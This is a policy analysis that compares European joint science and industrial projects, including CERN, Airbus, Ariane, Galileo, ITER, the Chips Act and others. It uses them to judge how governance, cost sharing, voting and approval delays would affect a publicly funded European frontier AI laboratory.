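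The development budget was unrealistic too. The Court says that space programmes typically need a reserve of 10–40% for surprises, and Galileo's budget had none. The budget also didn't cover security. Officials added security requirements in 2004, which cost about €120 million and led to 1,000 requests for design changes. Europe's leading space companies had formed a joint venture to act as main contractor, which left ESA with no other bidder. ESA's reports linked the delays partly to the joint venture's choice of subcontractors, which was based more on sharing work between countries than on cost or speed.

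Nobody had effective authority over the Galileo satellite navigation programme. The Galileo Joint Undertaking was supposed to supervise ESA, but ESA was one of its two founding members and in practice followed its own rules. The Commission did not direct the programme either, and the auditors described the programme as lacking a "helmsman". By the end of 2008, Galileo was five years late and had no operational satellites.

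In 2007 governments gave up on private investment in Galileo and moved the whole cost to the EU budget. The estimate had risen to €5.58 billion, about three times the €1.8 billion that taxpayers were expected to pay under the 2000 plan. ESA became the purchasing agent and took over as main contractor for the test satellites. According to ITS International's *Europe's satellite projects late and over budget*, which relies on a Euractiv report, France's Court of Auditors later expected Galileo to cost $11 billion in total. The reorganised programme did produce a working system, which opened its basic service in 2016, eight years late. ESA says it has since served more than five billion smartphone users.

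Whether Galileo leads the world depends on the measure. A receiver works out its position from its distance to several satellites, and it calculates each distance from the time a signal takes to arrive. If a satellite broadcasts slightly wrong information about its orbit or clock, the calculated distance will be off by an amount called the signal-in-space range error. *Signal-in-space range error and positioning accuracy of BDS-3* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2022) reports an error of 0.40 metres for Galileo, 0.52 for the main satellites of China's BeiDou, 0.59 for GPS and 2.33 for Russia's GLONASS.

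GPS has since improved. In *The 2024 GPS accuracy improvement initiative*, Montenbruck and Steigenberger (2025) found that GPS error on a restricted two-frequency signal stayed around 50 centimetres for more than a decade. It then fell to about 30 centimetres in March 2024, after the operators switched two satellites to better clocks and sent corrections to others more often. This narrowed Galileo's lead but did not end it. In *Galileo Performance Reports for Q1 2026 are now available!*, the European GNSS Service Centre gives an average error of at most 29 centimetres for two-frequency signals and 53 centimetres for single-frequency ones, though the GPS and Galileo averages may be calculated differently.

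For someone holding a phone, these differences are small beside the errors that buildings, the atmosphere and the receiver add. In *Correction*, Hernando-Ramiro reports a receiver test in which the average horizontal error was 2.24 metres for GPS and 3.21 metres for Galileo. When the testers weakened the signals by 20 decibels, the errors were 3.41 and 13.3 metres respectively. One test cannot settle the ranking, but it is a good reason for caution about ESA's description of Galileo as the world's most precise system. Galileo broadcasts some of the most accurate signals in the world, but they do not always give users a better position.

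### What the successes had in common

| | CERN | Airbus | Ariane | Galileo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From go-ahead to first use | 1953–1959 | 1969–1974 | 1973–1979 | 1999–2016 |
| Best position reached | Highest-energy collider, since 2009 | More deliveries than Boeing, first in 2003 | About half of commercial launches, under Ariane 4 | Among the most accurate signals |
| Cost | LHC: 6.5 billion Swiss francs | About $18 billion in subsidised financing, by the WTO's count | Ariane 6: about €4 billion | About $11 billion |
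| Who paid | Member states | Governments through loans, and the companies | ESA's members, mainly France at first | EU budget and ESA's members |
| Customers | Physicists, free of charge | Airlines | Satellite operators and governments | Anyone with a receiver, free of charge |
| Who took decisions | Director-general and council | Partner companies jointly, one management from 2001 | CNES for the early rockets | Nobody clearly until 2007, then the Commission and ESA |

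In the successful periods, one organisation was clearly in charge of the engineering. CERN had a single site and its own staff, and CNES ran the early Ariane programme. Galileo recovered after ESA took control of purchasing. Airbus is a partial exception because it became competitive while still a consortium, but the partners agreed on one aircraft at a time, assembled it in one place and sold it through one organisation.

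Governments also kept funding projects that were slow to show results. Airbus went years without selling many aircraft, and CERN waited decades for its first Nobel Prize. A funder who judged either project after one parliamentary term might reasonably have closed it. The same patience sustained the A380 and a non-reusable Ariane 6, so patience is useful only if someone can change the plan.

American mistakes helped CERN and Ariane more than European historians tend to admit. Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, the LHC's rival, and NASA's reliance on the Shuttle left launch customers for Ariane. A new AI developer cannot plan on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese companies all making such a mistake at once.

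Demand for aircraft was also easier to secure. Tan and colleagues point out that airlines in the 1960s were few, stable and often state-owned, so European governments could help to guarantee orders. AI has hundreds of millions of individual users, who can change supplier in minutes. They report that Le Chat, the chatbot of the French company Mistral, had less than 4% of the French market in 2025, and conclude that governments will have to help on the supply side, by paying for computing power, researchers and models. That seems too pessimistic about public demand. Ministries, hospitals and armed forces buy a great deal of software, and their orders could support a developer as the Ministry of Defence supported Skynet. But officials would soon resent having to use a model noticeably worse than the one on their phones.

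Galileo avoided this problem in a way that an AI developer could not. Every smartphone sold in the EU's single market can receive Galileo, and phones combine its signals with those of GPS, so a second system improves the result even if it is no better than the first. AI models are mostly substitutes, so a programmer who can use the best one gains little from also having one that is six months behind, except as insurance against losing access. Public funders may well find that insurance worth paying for, as they did with Galileo, but it will not bring the developer much revenue in ordinary years.

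### Ten years or ten weeks

The analogy is weakest on speed. Tan and colleagues contrast the decades-long product timelines of 1960s aerospace with quarterly releases in AI. Development time alone understates the difference, since Airbus needed only four years to bring the A320 from launch to service. The investment was safe because the aircraft stayed competitive for so long.

| Product | From go-ahead to first use | How long it stayed competitive |
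|---|---|---|
| LHC | 14 years (1994–2008) | Still the most powerful collider |
| Airbus A320 | 4 years (1984–1988) | Updated versions still sell |
| Ariane 4 | 6 years (1982–1988) | About 15 years |
| Ariane 6 | 10 years (2014–2024) | Reusable rockets had overtaken it before its first flight |
| Galileo, first generation | 17 years (1999–2016) | Still in service |
| Leading AI model | Months | Months |

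Galileo's current schedule is slow by the standards of frontier AI. The two satellites that ESA launched in December 2025 entered service in May and July 2026, after five and seven months of positioning and testing. Anthropic released, withdrew and restored Fable 5 within that time. The next generation of Galileo satellites has been under contract since 2021, according to ESA (2026), and ESA's *New brain for Galileo* (2026) describes six of them as still on the assembly line in October. This pace causes little concern because the satellites already in orbit work well and GPS also improves slowly.

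A delay of that length would ruin a plan to reach the AI frontier. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew seventeenfold in the two years to the end of 2025. If a public laboratory had ordered enough chips at the end of 2023 to match OpenAI's capacity at that time, and received them two years late, it would have opened with about 6% of OpenAI's capacity. Ariane 6 was four years late, and Galileo's development phase was five years late. The LHC was three years late but was still the best particle collider in the world when it opened.

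Frontier AI also requires faster spending. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly as much as the French auditors' estimate for all of Galileo. Juijn and colleagues' plan for a European AI laboratory would cost about €10.5 billion a year, whereas CERN spent an average of less than half a billion Swiss francs a year building the LHC. European governments have shown that they can sustain moderate payments for decades, but none of the four projects required them to spend at anything like this rate.

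Some of an AI developer's assets last. A data centre's buildings and power supply can serve several generations of chips, much as CERN's tunnel served two accelerators, and an experienced team becomes more valuable with each model it trains. Software is also easier to correct than hardware. A laboratory that chose a poor training method could change it for the next run, but the engineers of Ariane 6 could not add reusability to a nearly finished rocket. A newcomer can also start from an open-weight model, whereas a manufacturer in 1965, as Tan and colleagues note, could not simply copy Boeing's 707.

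These differences suggest that governments should make a long-term commitment to a team and its supply of computing power, and let the team choose the models. Governments approved the LHC, the A300 and Ariane 6 as machines with agreed designs, but an AI developer would need to abandon a design within weeks if a better one appeared. The Centre for Future Generations accepts much of this, despite the name of its proposal. Its blueprint takes its research structure mainly from ARPA, the American defence research agency, where programme directors choose projects and move money between them with little interference. It would combine such programmes, open to universities and companies, with in-house teams for work that needs secrecy or close collaboration. European governments have more experience agreeing on a machine than giving one person that much freedom over shared money.

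## Which European joint projects fell short, and why?

Before Ariane, European governments spent about ten years on Europa, a rocket that never put a satellite into orbit. Later joint projects in fusion, neuroscience, chips, internet search and cloud computing also missed the goals that had persuaded governments to fund them, though most produced something useful.

### Machines built in pieces

The Europa rocket began as a way to use Blue Streak, a missile the British government had cancelled in 1960. Britain and six other countries formed the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO) and divided the work among themselves. British companies built the first stage, French companies the second and German companies the third. Italy supplied test satellites, Belgium and the Netherlands worked on guidance and radio links, and Australia provided the first launch site. Each government hired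 and supervised its own companies, and ELDO's secretariat in Paris had little power to overrule them.

According to ESA's *Fifty years since first ELDO launch* (2014), the first flight, in June 1964, tested only the British stage, Blue Streak. ELDO then tried to reach orbit four times between 1968 and 1971. The German stage failed on the first two attempts. On the third, all the stages fired but the cover protecting the satellite did not come off. CNES attributes the last failure to a malfunction in the unit that measured the rocket's motion. Blue Streak worked well throughout, and a history published by ESA credits its rapid development to American know-how in its design.

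ELDO's first cost estimate was £70 million, and by 1966 it had more than doubled. According to daviddarling.info, Britain and Italy pulled out in 1969, leaving France and Germany to pay 90% of the cost of an improved version of its rocket, Europa 2. Europa 2 flew once, and the two governments abandoned it in April 1973.

Ariane is the best evidence that Europa's management was at fault. Its engineers started from the first stage of a planned successor to Europa, and many of the same companies worked on both rockets. But CNES managed the whole Ariane rocket, which reached orbit on its first flight. ESRO, a separate organisation for scientific satellites that shared several members with ELDO, had seven satellites launched between 1968 and 1972, according to the hobby site Bricks in Space. Its record is weaker evidence because ESRO bought its launches from the United States and so avoided the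 hardest part, developing a rocket.

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, divides work in a similar way among seven members: the EU, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. According to Nuclear Engineering International, they contribute little cash and mostly supply components, systems or buildings. Each member wants its own companies to learn to make the difficult parts, so European companies are responsible for five of the nine sections of the reactor's steel vessel and Korean companies for the other four. In 2022 ITER's managers disclosed that the edges of the first sections did not match closely enough for the planned welding, and that cooling pipes on the heat shields had cracked.

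By TechSpot's figures, ITER's cost has grown from about $5 billion to more than $22 billion, and the schedule its managers presented in 2024 would add another €5 billion. That schedule moved the start of operation from 2025 to 2034, which many news reports described as a delay of about a decade. ITER (2024) points out that the 2025 date was for a brief, low-energy test of little scientific value, while the machine that starts in 2034 will be much more complete. The later milestones moved less. ITER now expects full magnetic energy in 2036, three years later than under the 2016 plan, and operation with its intended fuel, deuterium and tritium, in 2039, four years later. Nobody has built a reactor like this before, so a single builder would probably have been late too, though it would not have needed companies on two continents to learn how to make the same vessel.

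### Goals the partners did not share

In 2005, France and Germany announced Quaero, a European search engine nicknamed the "Digital Airbus", according to vLex. President Jacques Chirac presented it as an answer to Google and Yahoo. French companies wanted it to search audio and video, while German companies wanted it to search text, according to EUobserver's *Germany ditches France in 'Quaero' internet project*. Germany left around the end of 2006. Its officials had found the French government difficult to work with and doubted that Quaero would ever compete with Google, according to The Register's *Germany and France split on Google-beater* (2007).

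Each country then ran its own programme. Germany gave €120 million to Theseus, and France gave €99 million to Quaero, which had a five-year budget of €199 million according to the Mail & Guardian. That was about €40 million a year, while Google spent about $1.2 billion on research and development in 2006. Quaero's researchers produced tools for analysing audio and video, but no public rival to Google.

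The partners in Gaia-X, a Franco-German cloud computing initiative from 2019, never agreed on its purpose. Urgent Communications' *Cloud burst* reports that in September 2020 Ursula von der Leyen promised "a European cloud" based on Gaia-X. The organisation says it never planned to build one, according to berthub.eu's *Gaia-X is a distraction which should be abandoned*. Gaia-X writes common rules and software so that companies can exchange data between providers' systems. Its members include Amazon and Microsoft, the companies that many politicians hoped it would displace.

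Forrester's *Gaia-X And The Sovereign Cloud* found that Gaia-X had brought no production-ready services to market. Its chief executive, Ulrich Ahle, denies in *Gaia-X Lives* that it has failed, and aerospace and nuclear companies have begun to test its latest software. Il Sole 24 Ore credits it with a solid framework of rules but sees no proof yet that the market wants to use it. Gaia-X has failed to become the European cloud that von der Leyen promised, though it may still succeed as a standards body.

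The Human Brain Project had a clearer goal, but few neuroscientists believed in it. It started in 2013 with a promise of €1 billion over ten years, and its founder, Henry Markram, said it would simulate the human brain cell by cell within that time. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* reports that in 2014 Markram and the other two members of the executive committee cut much of the research on cognition, and a network of 18 laboratories left. More than 150 scientists signed a letter to the Commission complaining that the project was poorly managed and had partly lost its scientific direction. An independent panel recommended clearer goals and the return of the cognitive research. In February 2015 the project's directors abolished the executive committee and gave its powers to a larger board.

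By 2023 the Human Brain Project had received €607 million, €406 million of it from the EU, but it hadn't simulated a brain. Its researchers had mapped about 200 brain regions in three dimensions, built personalised brain models for a 356-patient trial of epilepsy surgery, and put their data and software on a shared platform called EBRAINS. One of their most detailed models, of a region important for memory, covered about 5 million neurons, roughly 0.006% of the 86 billion in a human brain. An expert panel appointed by the European Commission reached a "strongly positive conclusion" about the project, according to EBRAINS's *Independent expert report*.

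The praise and the criticism are compatible, because the project produced a great deal of good neuroscience but could not have reached its original goal with any amount of money. Biologists did not know enough about how brain cells connect and behave. Timothy O'Leary, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, doubts that the project would have got its funding "without some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal". If he is right, the goal that later caused the project's problems also helped it win the funding competition.

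Henry Markram's committee at the Human Brain Project had the central control that ELDO, the earlier European rocket programme, lacked, and used it to impose a plan that the participants rejected. The larger board that replaced it avoided further disputes, but the work then spread across 155 institutions, which received an average of about €4 million each over the decade. Both critics and organisers complained of fragmentation. In the project's last three years, managers tried to connect the groups through EBRAINS, a shared research platform, and partly succeeded.

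### Too little money and too few buyers

The EU's Chips Act, which the Commission proposed in 2022, set a target for the EU to produce 20% by value of the world's cutting-edge and sustainable chips by 2030, double its supposed share of 10%. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU’s strategy for microchips* (2025) explains that the two percentages measured different things. The 10% was European companies' share of revenue across the whole industry, including design and equipment. But "cutting-edge" meant chips below 5 nanometres, a label for the most advanced manufacturing processes. According to the auditors, no factory in the EU could make chips below 22 nanometres in 2020.

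The Commission announced €43 billion of public and policy-driven investment and expected private companies to add about as much. ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chip-making machines, had estimated that a 20% share would take about €251 billion, nearly three times the combined total. The head of the chipmaker NXP put the cost at €500 billion, according to Bits&Chips. The Commission was responsible for only about €4.5 billion. National governments and companies controlled nearly all the rest, and the Commission had no mandate to coordinate their spending. It had also skipped the usual impact assessment because of the pandemic chip shortage, and had not fully analysed why a similar 2013 strategy had failed.

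The auditors cite a forecast that Europe's share of industry revenue will reach only 11.7% in 2030. *The European Chips Act* (Lotito, 2026) reports that the EU's manufacturing capacity is projected to grow 38% by 2030, but the rest of the world is expanding about as fast, so the EU's share would stay at around 8%. Investment has nevertheless risen to about five times its level before the Act, and most of the new factories have yet to start production. Science|Business reports that Pierre Chastanet, head of the Commission's microelectronics unit, told a conference that the Act had kept Europe's share stable while the world market doubled. This was an achievement, since earlier policies had let that share fall, but it was not what the Commission had promised.

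More money alone would not have met the target. European manufacturers mostly buy older types of chip, and in a 2022 Commission survey they said they expected to keep doing so. Only two of the planned factories the auditors examined would have made chips below 5 nanometres, and the company behind both put them on hold. Intel later cancelled a €30 billion factory in Magdeburg, for which the German government had offered nearly €10 billion. Its chief executive said Intel had invested too much, too early, without enough demand.

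In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a second Chips Act that puts more emphasis on buyers. Public bodies could favour secure supplies when they buy equipment containing chips, and a new advanced factory could begin pilot production between 2030 and 2033. The *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) still refers to the 2030 target, but officials have not said how much money they want. They also know little about who would buy the chips. Lotito notes that the survey of industrial users for the Commission's evaluation received seven responses.

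The European Processor Initiative had a committed buyer and still ran late. EuroHPC funds the programme to supply European supercomputers with a European processor. SiPearl, a French company that grew out of the programme, designed the first one, Rhea1. SiPearl switched on the first samples on 13 May 2026 and planned to start deliveries by the end of the year, five years late according to heise online's *Europe's "most complex server processor" is running* (2026). eeNews Europe gives the original date as the end of 2022, which would make the delay four years. The supercomputing centre in Jülich, Germany, planned to install more than 2,600 of the processors, according to heise online's *Europe's first HPC ARM processor lands at TSMC*. The centre was able to open its new machine, Jupiter, without them in September 2025 because Nvidia chips do most of the computing.

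Byrne's *SiPearl Targets European Supercomputer* reports that Rhea's specifications changed considerably during development, and that SiPearl received more than €40 million from the EU and €80 million from a further funding round. A widely quoted industry estimate puts the cost of designing a chip of this generation at about $300 million. Lack of money is therefore a plausible cause of the delay, but so are the design changes and the inexperience of SiPearl, which was founded in 2019. The delay has also made Rhea1 less useful, because it uses processor cores that Arm, a British company, introduced in 2020 and has since replaced twice. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the chip.

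### Problems that successful projects shared

Some of these problems also occurred in projects that reached the frontier.

| Problem | Projects that fell short | Successful projects with the same problem |
|---|---|---|
| Work split by country | Europa, ITER | Airbus, Ariane, Galileo |
| Nobody in charge of the whole design | Europa, Gaia-X | Galileo until 2007 |
| Vague, disputed or impossible goal | Human Brain Project, Quaero, Gaia-X | None |
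| Too little money for the goal | Chips Act, Quaero, possibly Rhea1 | Galileo at first |
| No committed buyers | Gaia-X, the most advanced chip factories | Airbus in the mid-1970s, Galileo |

Splitting work by country does the most damage when nobody has the authority to settle problems between the parts. In ELDO, no one could force a national contractor to fix its rocket stage to suit the others. The split alone cannot explain failure, since Airbus also divided its work by country and still caught up with Boeing. Each Airbus partner had a financial interest in selling the finished aircraft.

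Many successful projects also started with budgets that were too small. Galileo and the LHC both went over budget, but governments paid the difference. By contrast, Britain left ELDO, and the Commission could not have covered the shortfall in the Chips Act. A new AI developer's first budget will probably be too small as well, so getting it right matters less than whether members have agreed in advance how to handle an increase.

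A poor goal is the only problem in the table that none of the four successes had. Their engineers could check whether a beam had reached its planned energy or a satellite had reached its orbit. In Quaero and Gaia-X, partners could sign the same agreement while expecting different things from it, and more money would not have resolved the difference. Eleven famous projects are too few to prove a rule, and people may judge a goal more kindly once a project has succeeded. Still, a safety-focused frontier developer could easily have the same problem. One government may join for independence from American suppliers, another for safety research and a third to support its own AI companies. They would need to decide at the start which aim takes priority when a test delays a release or a better model requires foreign chips.

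### Do other large projects do better?

Large projects run late and over budget almost everywhere. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Bent Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner report that of more than 16,000 projects from many countries, only 8.5% met both their budget and their schedule, and only 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits. NASA's James Webb Space Telescope cost about twice its 2009 budget and launched more than seven years later than that budget assumed. Intel was supposed to deliver Aurora, a supercomputer for a US government laboratory, in 2018, but finished installing it in 2023, after a complete redesign. That delay is about as long as Rhea1's.

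Cost overruns depend heavily on the type of project. Flyvbjerg and Gardner calculate that solar farms exceed their budgets by 1% on average and nuclear power stations by 120%. They attribute much of the difference to repetition. A solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels, so builders improve as they go, while each nuclear station is close to a new design. An AI data centre consists of identical racks of chips, so its overruns should be closer to a solar farm's. Training a frontier model involves more uncertain research, but a laboratory can test its methods on smaller models before it commits most of its computing time.

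European joint projects therefore do not look unusually late, but the American government often had another supplier to fall back on. While Intel struggled with Aurora, a different government laboratory opened Frontier, an AMD-based supercomputer that became the world's fastest in 2022. Jülich had similar protection because it had bought Nvidia chips as well as ordering Rhea1. A coalition that put all its AI money into one laboratory would have no such protection from a long delay unless its members kept paying for access to other developers' models.

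## How do national shares, votes and budget rules slow joint projects?

In 2005 governments stopped work on Galileo for half a year while they argued over contracts and control centres. ESA tries to prevent such disputes by promising each member state roughly as much work as it pays for.

### Geographic return

ESA measures each country's share of the work with a ratio called the return coefficient:

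return coefficient = share of the weighted value of contracts ÷ share of contributions

ESA calculates a return coefficient for each country by dividing its share of contracts by its share of budget contributions. A country that pays 10% of the budget and wins 9% of the contracts has a coefficient of 0.9. ESA's convention, in the edition hosted by gov.pl, sets the ideal at 1. The calculation covers only contracts placed in member states. The Council, where the member states sit, weights contracts by technological interest, so a new sensor can count for more than routine work of the same price.

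ESA updates the coefficients every quarter and formally reviews them every five years. The Council sets a minimum coefficient, which can't be below 0.8. If a country seems likely to miss it, the director general must propose a remedy, which takes precedence over the normal purchasing rules. According to ESA, invitations to tender often limit bidding to companies from named countries, and auditors check where companies do the work. Each programme also has its own minimum, so a country can't use a surplus in one to offset a shortfall in another.

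CEPS's *Building a European competitive edge in space* (2026), a Brussels think tank's task force report, credits ESA's geo-return rule with keeping members together and getting governments to fund their space industries. But it finds that the rule now limits competition and keeps the industry fragmented. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness recommended abolishing the rule, according to European Spaceflight's *EU Report Advocates for Scrapping ESA Geo-Return Policy*. ESPI's *Directors Perspective September 2024* (2024) objected that this would remove the core of public space funding without a plan for significant new EU money.

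Governments still want the geo-return rule. European Spaceflight's *ESA Director General Reaffirms Geo-Return Policy as “Fundamental”* reports that ESA's director general, Josef Aschbacher, called it "very fundamental". SpacePolicyOnline's *ESA Member States Pledge Record Level of Funding* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the members pledged a record €22 billion for three years, 17% more than in 2022 after inflation. They might have pledged more even without the rule, because the war in Ukraine had made satellites and rockets more urgent.

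The delay and expense caused by geographic return are harder to measure. CEPS reports that ESA takes about 33 weeks to process a contract and NASA 18, but the rule is only one possible reason. Better figures come from joint weapons projects, which often divide work in the same way. The National Audit Office's *Maximising the benefits of defence equipment co-operation* (2001) found five cases in which British officials had estimated the development cost of both a joint project and a national one.

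| Project | Partners | Joint cost, as % of national cost | Cost to each partner if split equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurofighter aircraft | 4 | 196% | 49% |
| Common frigate | 3 | 179% | 60% |
| Tornado aircraft | 3 | 161% | 54% |
| Merlin helicopter | 2 | 143% | 72% |
| TRACER armoured vehicle | 2 | 141% | 71% |

These estimates fit an old rule of thumb that the total cost of a joint project rises with the square root of the number of partners. If one country would pay F alone, each of n partners pays about F/√n, compared with F/n if cooperation added no costs. Five partners would each pay 45% of F instead of 20%. Cooperation is still worthwhile, but it saves each partner much less than an even split of F would. An AI laboratory's costs should rise more slowly with the number of partners, because much of its budget goes on chips that cost the same however many governments pay for them.

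The National Audit Office also found that cooperation had delayed joint purchases by 11 months on average. Consultants estimated that joint production achieved only about half the economies of scale of national production, partly because governments insisted on separate production lines. The longest delay in its examples came after Germany cut its order for a radar system from 28 to 5, and the partners took 42 months to renegotiate the price and get the programme approved again. But cooperation accounted for only £145 million of the net £1.3 billion in cost overruns.

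*Collaborative projects and the number of partner nations* (Hartley and Braddon, 2014) found no evidence that projects with more partners take longer to develop, though it had little data. Cooperation itself could still take time, even if each extra partner adds little delay.

In the late 1990s, ESA ministers already hoped that fixed national expectations would matter less in procurement. CEPS lists several ways to loosen the rule. ESA could choose suppliers first and then calculate what each country owes, which CEPS calls "fair contribution". It could also let countries move contributions between related programmes, or measure returns across a whole field instead of programme by programme. ESA is giving winning bidders more choice over where they spend the money, starting with launch contracts, according to Advanced Television's *ESA introduces Fair Return structure* (2024).

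### Five countries and €10 billion

Suppose five countries pay 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% of a €10 billion computing project. At about €61,000 per installed Blackwell chip, the price in Juijn and colleagues' plan, they can afford 164,000 chips. If each country wants its whole share spent at home, the largest cluster has 49,000 chips and the smallest 16,000.

ESA's lowest permitted minimum would allow a larger cluster. If the other four countries accept 80% of their shares, the biggest contributor, whose own share is 30%, can host 1 − 0.8 × (1 − 0.3) = 44% of the project. The table shows how long the largest cluster would take to complete a training run of 10^27 operations at 40% of its chips' 16-bit speed.

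| Rule | Cost of largest cluster | Chips | Time for 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on one site | €10 billion | 164,000 | 71 days |
| Each country gets at least 80% of its share | €4.4 billion | 72,000 | 160 days |
| Each country gets exactly its share | €3 billion | 49,000 | 235 days |

A model that took 235 days to train would probably be out of date before the run finished. The smallest of these three clusters could complete a run of 10^26 operations, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models took, in only 24 days. The split therefore does serious harm only if the laboratory wants to train very large models.

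Linking the sites can make up for some of the loss. In the usual method, each site trains a copy of the model on different data, and after every step the sites combine their corrections to the parameters. For a model with a trillion parameters, those corrections come to 16 trillion bits if each is stored as a 16-bit number. Sending them over a connection of 400 gigabits per second takes 40 seconds. If the computation for each step takes 20 seconds, the chips spend two-thirds of their time waiting.

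The sites can instead work separately for many steps before they combine results. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers published DiLoCo, a method in which eight groups of chips exchanged updates 500 times less often than in ordinary training and matched its results. At that rate, the delay in the example falls to 0.4%. The models were tiny by frontier standards, but Google also trained its much larger Gemini Ultra model across several data centres, using fast private links.

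Other work is easier to divide among sites. Each small experiment or user request can run at a single site, and in the second stage of training, copies of the model at separate sites can attempt tasks and send back the results. But each of five sites would need its own power connection, building permits and secure building to protect its copy of the model from theft.

The countries could also put all the chips on one site and share out the rest of the spending. ESA's formula ignores contracts placed outside the member states, so chips bought from an American company would not count. In Juijn and colleagues' plan, chips account for a little over half of the capital cost. A similar €10 billion project would have about €4.7 billion left after buying them. The host country's companies could take 30% of that, while the other four countries supplied transformers, cooling equipment and engineering.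 Every coefficient would then be 1. But the other four governments would have to accept that most of the visible equipment was in the host country.

### Who votes, and on what

CERN's member states pay in proportion to national income, but each has one vote in the Council. Germany pays about a fifth of the budget and has no more votes than countries that pay less than 1%. A simple majority can settle most questions, though delegates usually seek consensus.

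ESA also gives each country one vote. Its convention, printed in Slovenia's official gazette (Uradni list, 2024), bases each country's mandatory contribution on its average national income over three years and caps it at 25% of the total. A country normally loses its vote if it owes more than its contribution for the current year.

The European Commission has half of the votes on EuroHPC's governing board, and the participating states have the other half. When the board decides on a particular supercomputer, the states' votes depend on how much each is paying towards it. A proposal needs 75% of all votes, so it must have the support of the Commission and of states paying at least half of the national contribution. A small contributor therefore has little influence over a purchase and can't block it.

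EU governments can create a joint undertaking by qualified majority, which means at least 55% of the countries with at least 65% of the population, but the EU's seven-year budget needs the approval of all 27 governments. In November 2020, Hungary and Poland blocked the budget for several weeks over a new rule linking EU money to the rule of law, which was unrelated to most of the programmes they were holding up.

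Unanimity becomes much harder to reach as a group grows. If each government has an independent 5% chance of objecting to a proposal, seven governments will all agree about 70% of the time (0.95^7), but 27 governments will all agree only about 25% of the time (0.95^27). In practice, governments bargain, and an objection more often leads to a concession, such as Galileo's second control centre, than to a final refusal.

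Which decisions need a vote matters as much as how large a majority they need. The Council of the European Space Agency (ESA) has to meet only twice a year, and members can't reopen a decision for 12 months unless they have the same majority that the original decision required. An AI laboratory could not wait months to change a training method. But ESA's director general awards most contracts without asking the Council, although the Council approves the purchasing plans for the largest contracts in advance.

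### How long approval takes

Governments that agree on a joint project still have to find the money. The Commission proposed the EU budget for 2014–2020 in June 2011, and governments and the European Parliament finished it in December 2013. The budget for 2021–2027 took from May 2018 to December 2020. The next one starts in January 2028, so a new laboratory that needs EU money before then must take it from existing programmes.

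Many national parliaments can authorise spending beyond their annual budgets, but ministers often make promises before they have that authorisation. According to ESA (2025), all of Norway's pledges at the November 2025 meeting, and some of Belgium's, still needed confirmation.

National money may also need state-aid approval, because EU law limits subsidies that could distort competition. A government notifies the Commission and normally can't pay until the Commission approves. A simple case takes about two months once the paperwork is complete, but a large joint project takes longer. Governments submitted early plans for a joint microelectronics programme in December 2021, and the Commission approved it in June 2023. Publicly funded research that the laboratory shares openly can fall outside these rules, but selling access to a model generally counts as commercial activity.

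An EDIC is the legal form for smaller groups of countries. To create one, the members first agree on statutes that set out contributions, votes and a headquarters. The host country recognises the consortium as an international body for tax purposes. The Commission then assesses the application, consults a committee of member states and adopts a decision that gives the consortium legal personality. The law creating EDICs took effect in January 2023, and the first consortium followed in February 2024. EFAI is due to use a fast-tracked version.

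Leading AI companies release new models about once a quarter, which gives a rough measure of these delays.

| Step | Time taken | Quarterly model releases in that time |
|---|---|---|
| ESA contract | 33 weeks | 2–3 |
| National budget cycle | 12 months | 4 |
| First EDIC, from the enabling law | 13 months | 4 |
| State-aid approval for joint microelectronics | 18 months | 6 |
| EU seven-year budget, from proposal to adoption | 29–31 months | 10 |
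| Interval between ESA's main funding meetings | 36 months | 12 |

The table probably understates the problem, because developers' spending grows while a joint budget awaits approval. If a leading developer's compute spending quadrupled each year, as Anthropic's has, it would be about 2.4 times as high after 33 weeks and 36 times as high after 31 months. A budget that looked generous when proposed could be small by the time it passed.

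Governments can take some of these steps at the same time, but deadlines also slip, as the one for AI gigafactories has. According to the Centre for Future Generations, EuroHPC began operating only 10 months after the Commission proposed it. But the Commission ran EuroHPC until September 2020, almost two years after its creation, and its first supercomputers opened in 2021.

### Designs for faster decisions

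ESA avoids deadlock mainly through optional programmes. About 80% of members' contributions go to programmes that each government can choose to join. Normally only the participants vote on them, so a government with no interest in rockets can't hold up a rocket programme. Two-thirds of the participants can end a programme if they also provide two-thirds of its money.

The drawback of optional funding is that governments choose what suits them. ESA's total budget rose to a record in 2025, but its exploration programme and the British contribution fell the most relative to earlier levels or plans, according to European Spaceflight's *Exploration and the UK Emerge as the Biggest Losers of CM25* (2025). An AI laboratory that relied on optional funding might find many governments willing to pay for a model in their own language but few for safety testing.

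The Centre for Future Generations shares this worry and wants to limit members' influence over which programmes receive money. It proposes one central site for sensitive work, with other programmes and computing hubs spread around Europe, partly so that more countries benefit. This is a mild form of geographic return, with no coefficient to meet.

A small founding group would make agreement easier, and the British defence estimates suggest it would also lower the total cost, but Hartley and Braddon's result is a reason not to expect much faster development. The Centre's own group would be large, with more than 30 governments from the EU and European Economic Area countries, Britain, Switzerland and Canada. To avoid vetoes, the Centre suggests strategic decisions could require a supermajority of all full members and another of the founders.

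The Centre would fill the governing board with political representatives but let the laboratory's leaders run daily operations. It takes this division from ESA, whose convention forbids the director general to accept instructions from governments. ESA's Council can appoint or dismiss the director general by a two-thirds majority. CERN and the early Ariane programme are the best evidence for giving leaders such authority, and the Human Brain Project shows the risk of doing so.

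The Centre blames unclear governance for EuroHPC's administrative problems, which included hiring only 21 additional staff in 2023, well short of its target. EuroHPC instead cited too few administrators and a shortage of specialists. Giving the director clearer powers would not have solved the specialist shortage unless they included the power to pay more.

Each of the Centre's ARPA-style programme directors would spend three months refining a plan and defending it to experts, then have five to seven years to carry it out. The main evidence for this design is ARPA's record, which includes the forerunner of the internet. But ARPA answers to one government and has never had to divide its money among countries. The Centre says it is too early to judge the British and German agencies that copied the model.

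Finally, the Centre wants members to commit most of the initial money before the laboratory opens, so that the laboratory can order chips and hire staff with confidence. It says CERN members commit for at least seven years, but CERN's convention barred withdrawals only during its first seven years. That period ended in 1961, and Yugoslavia left the same year.

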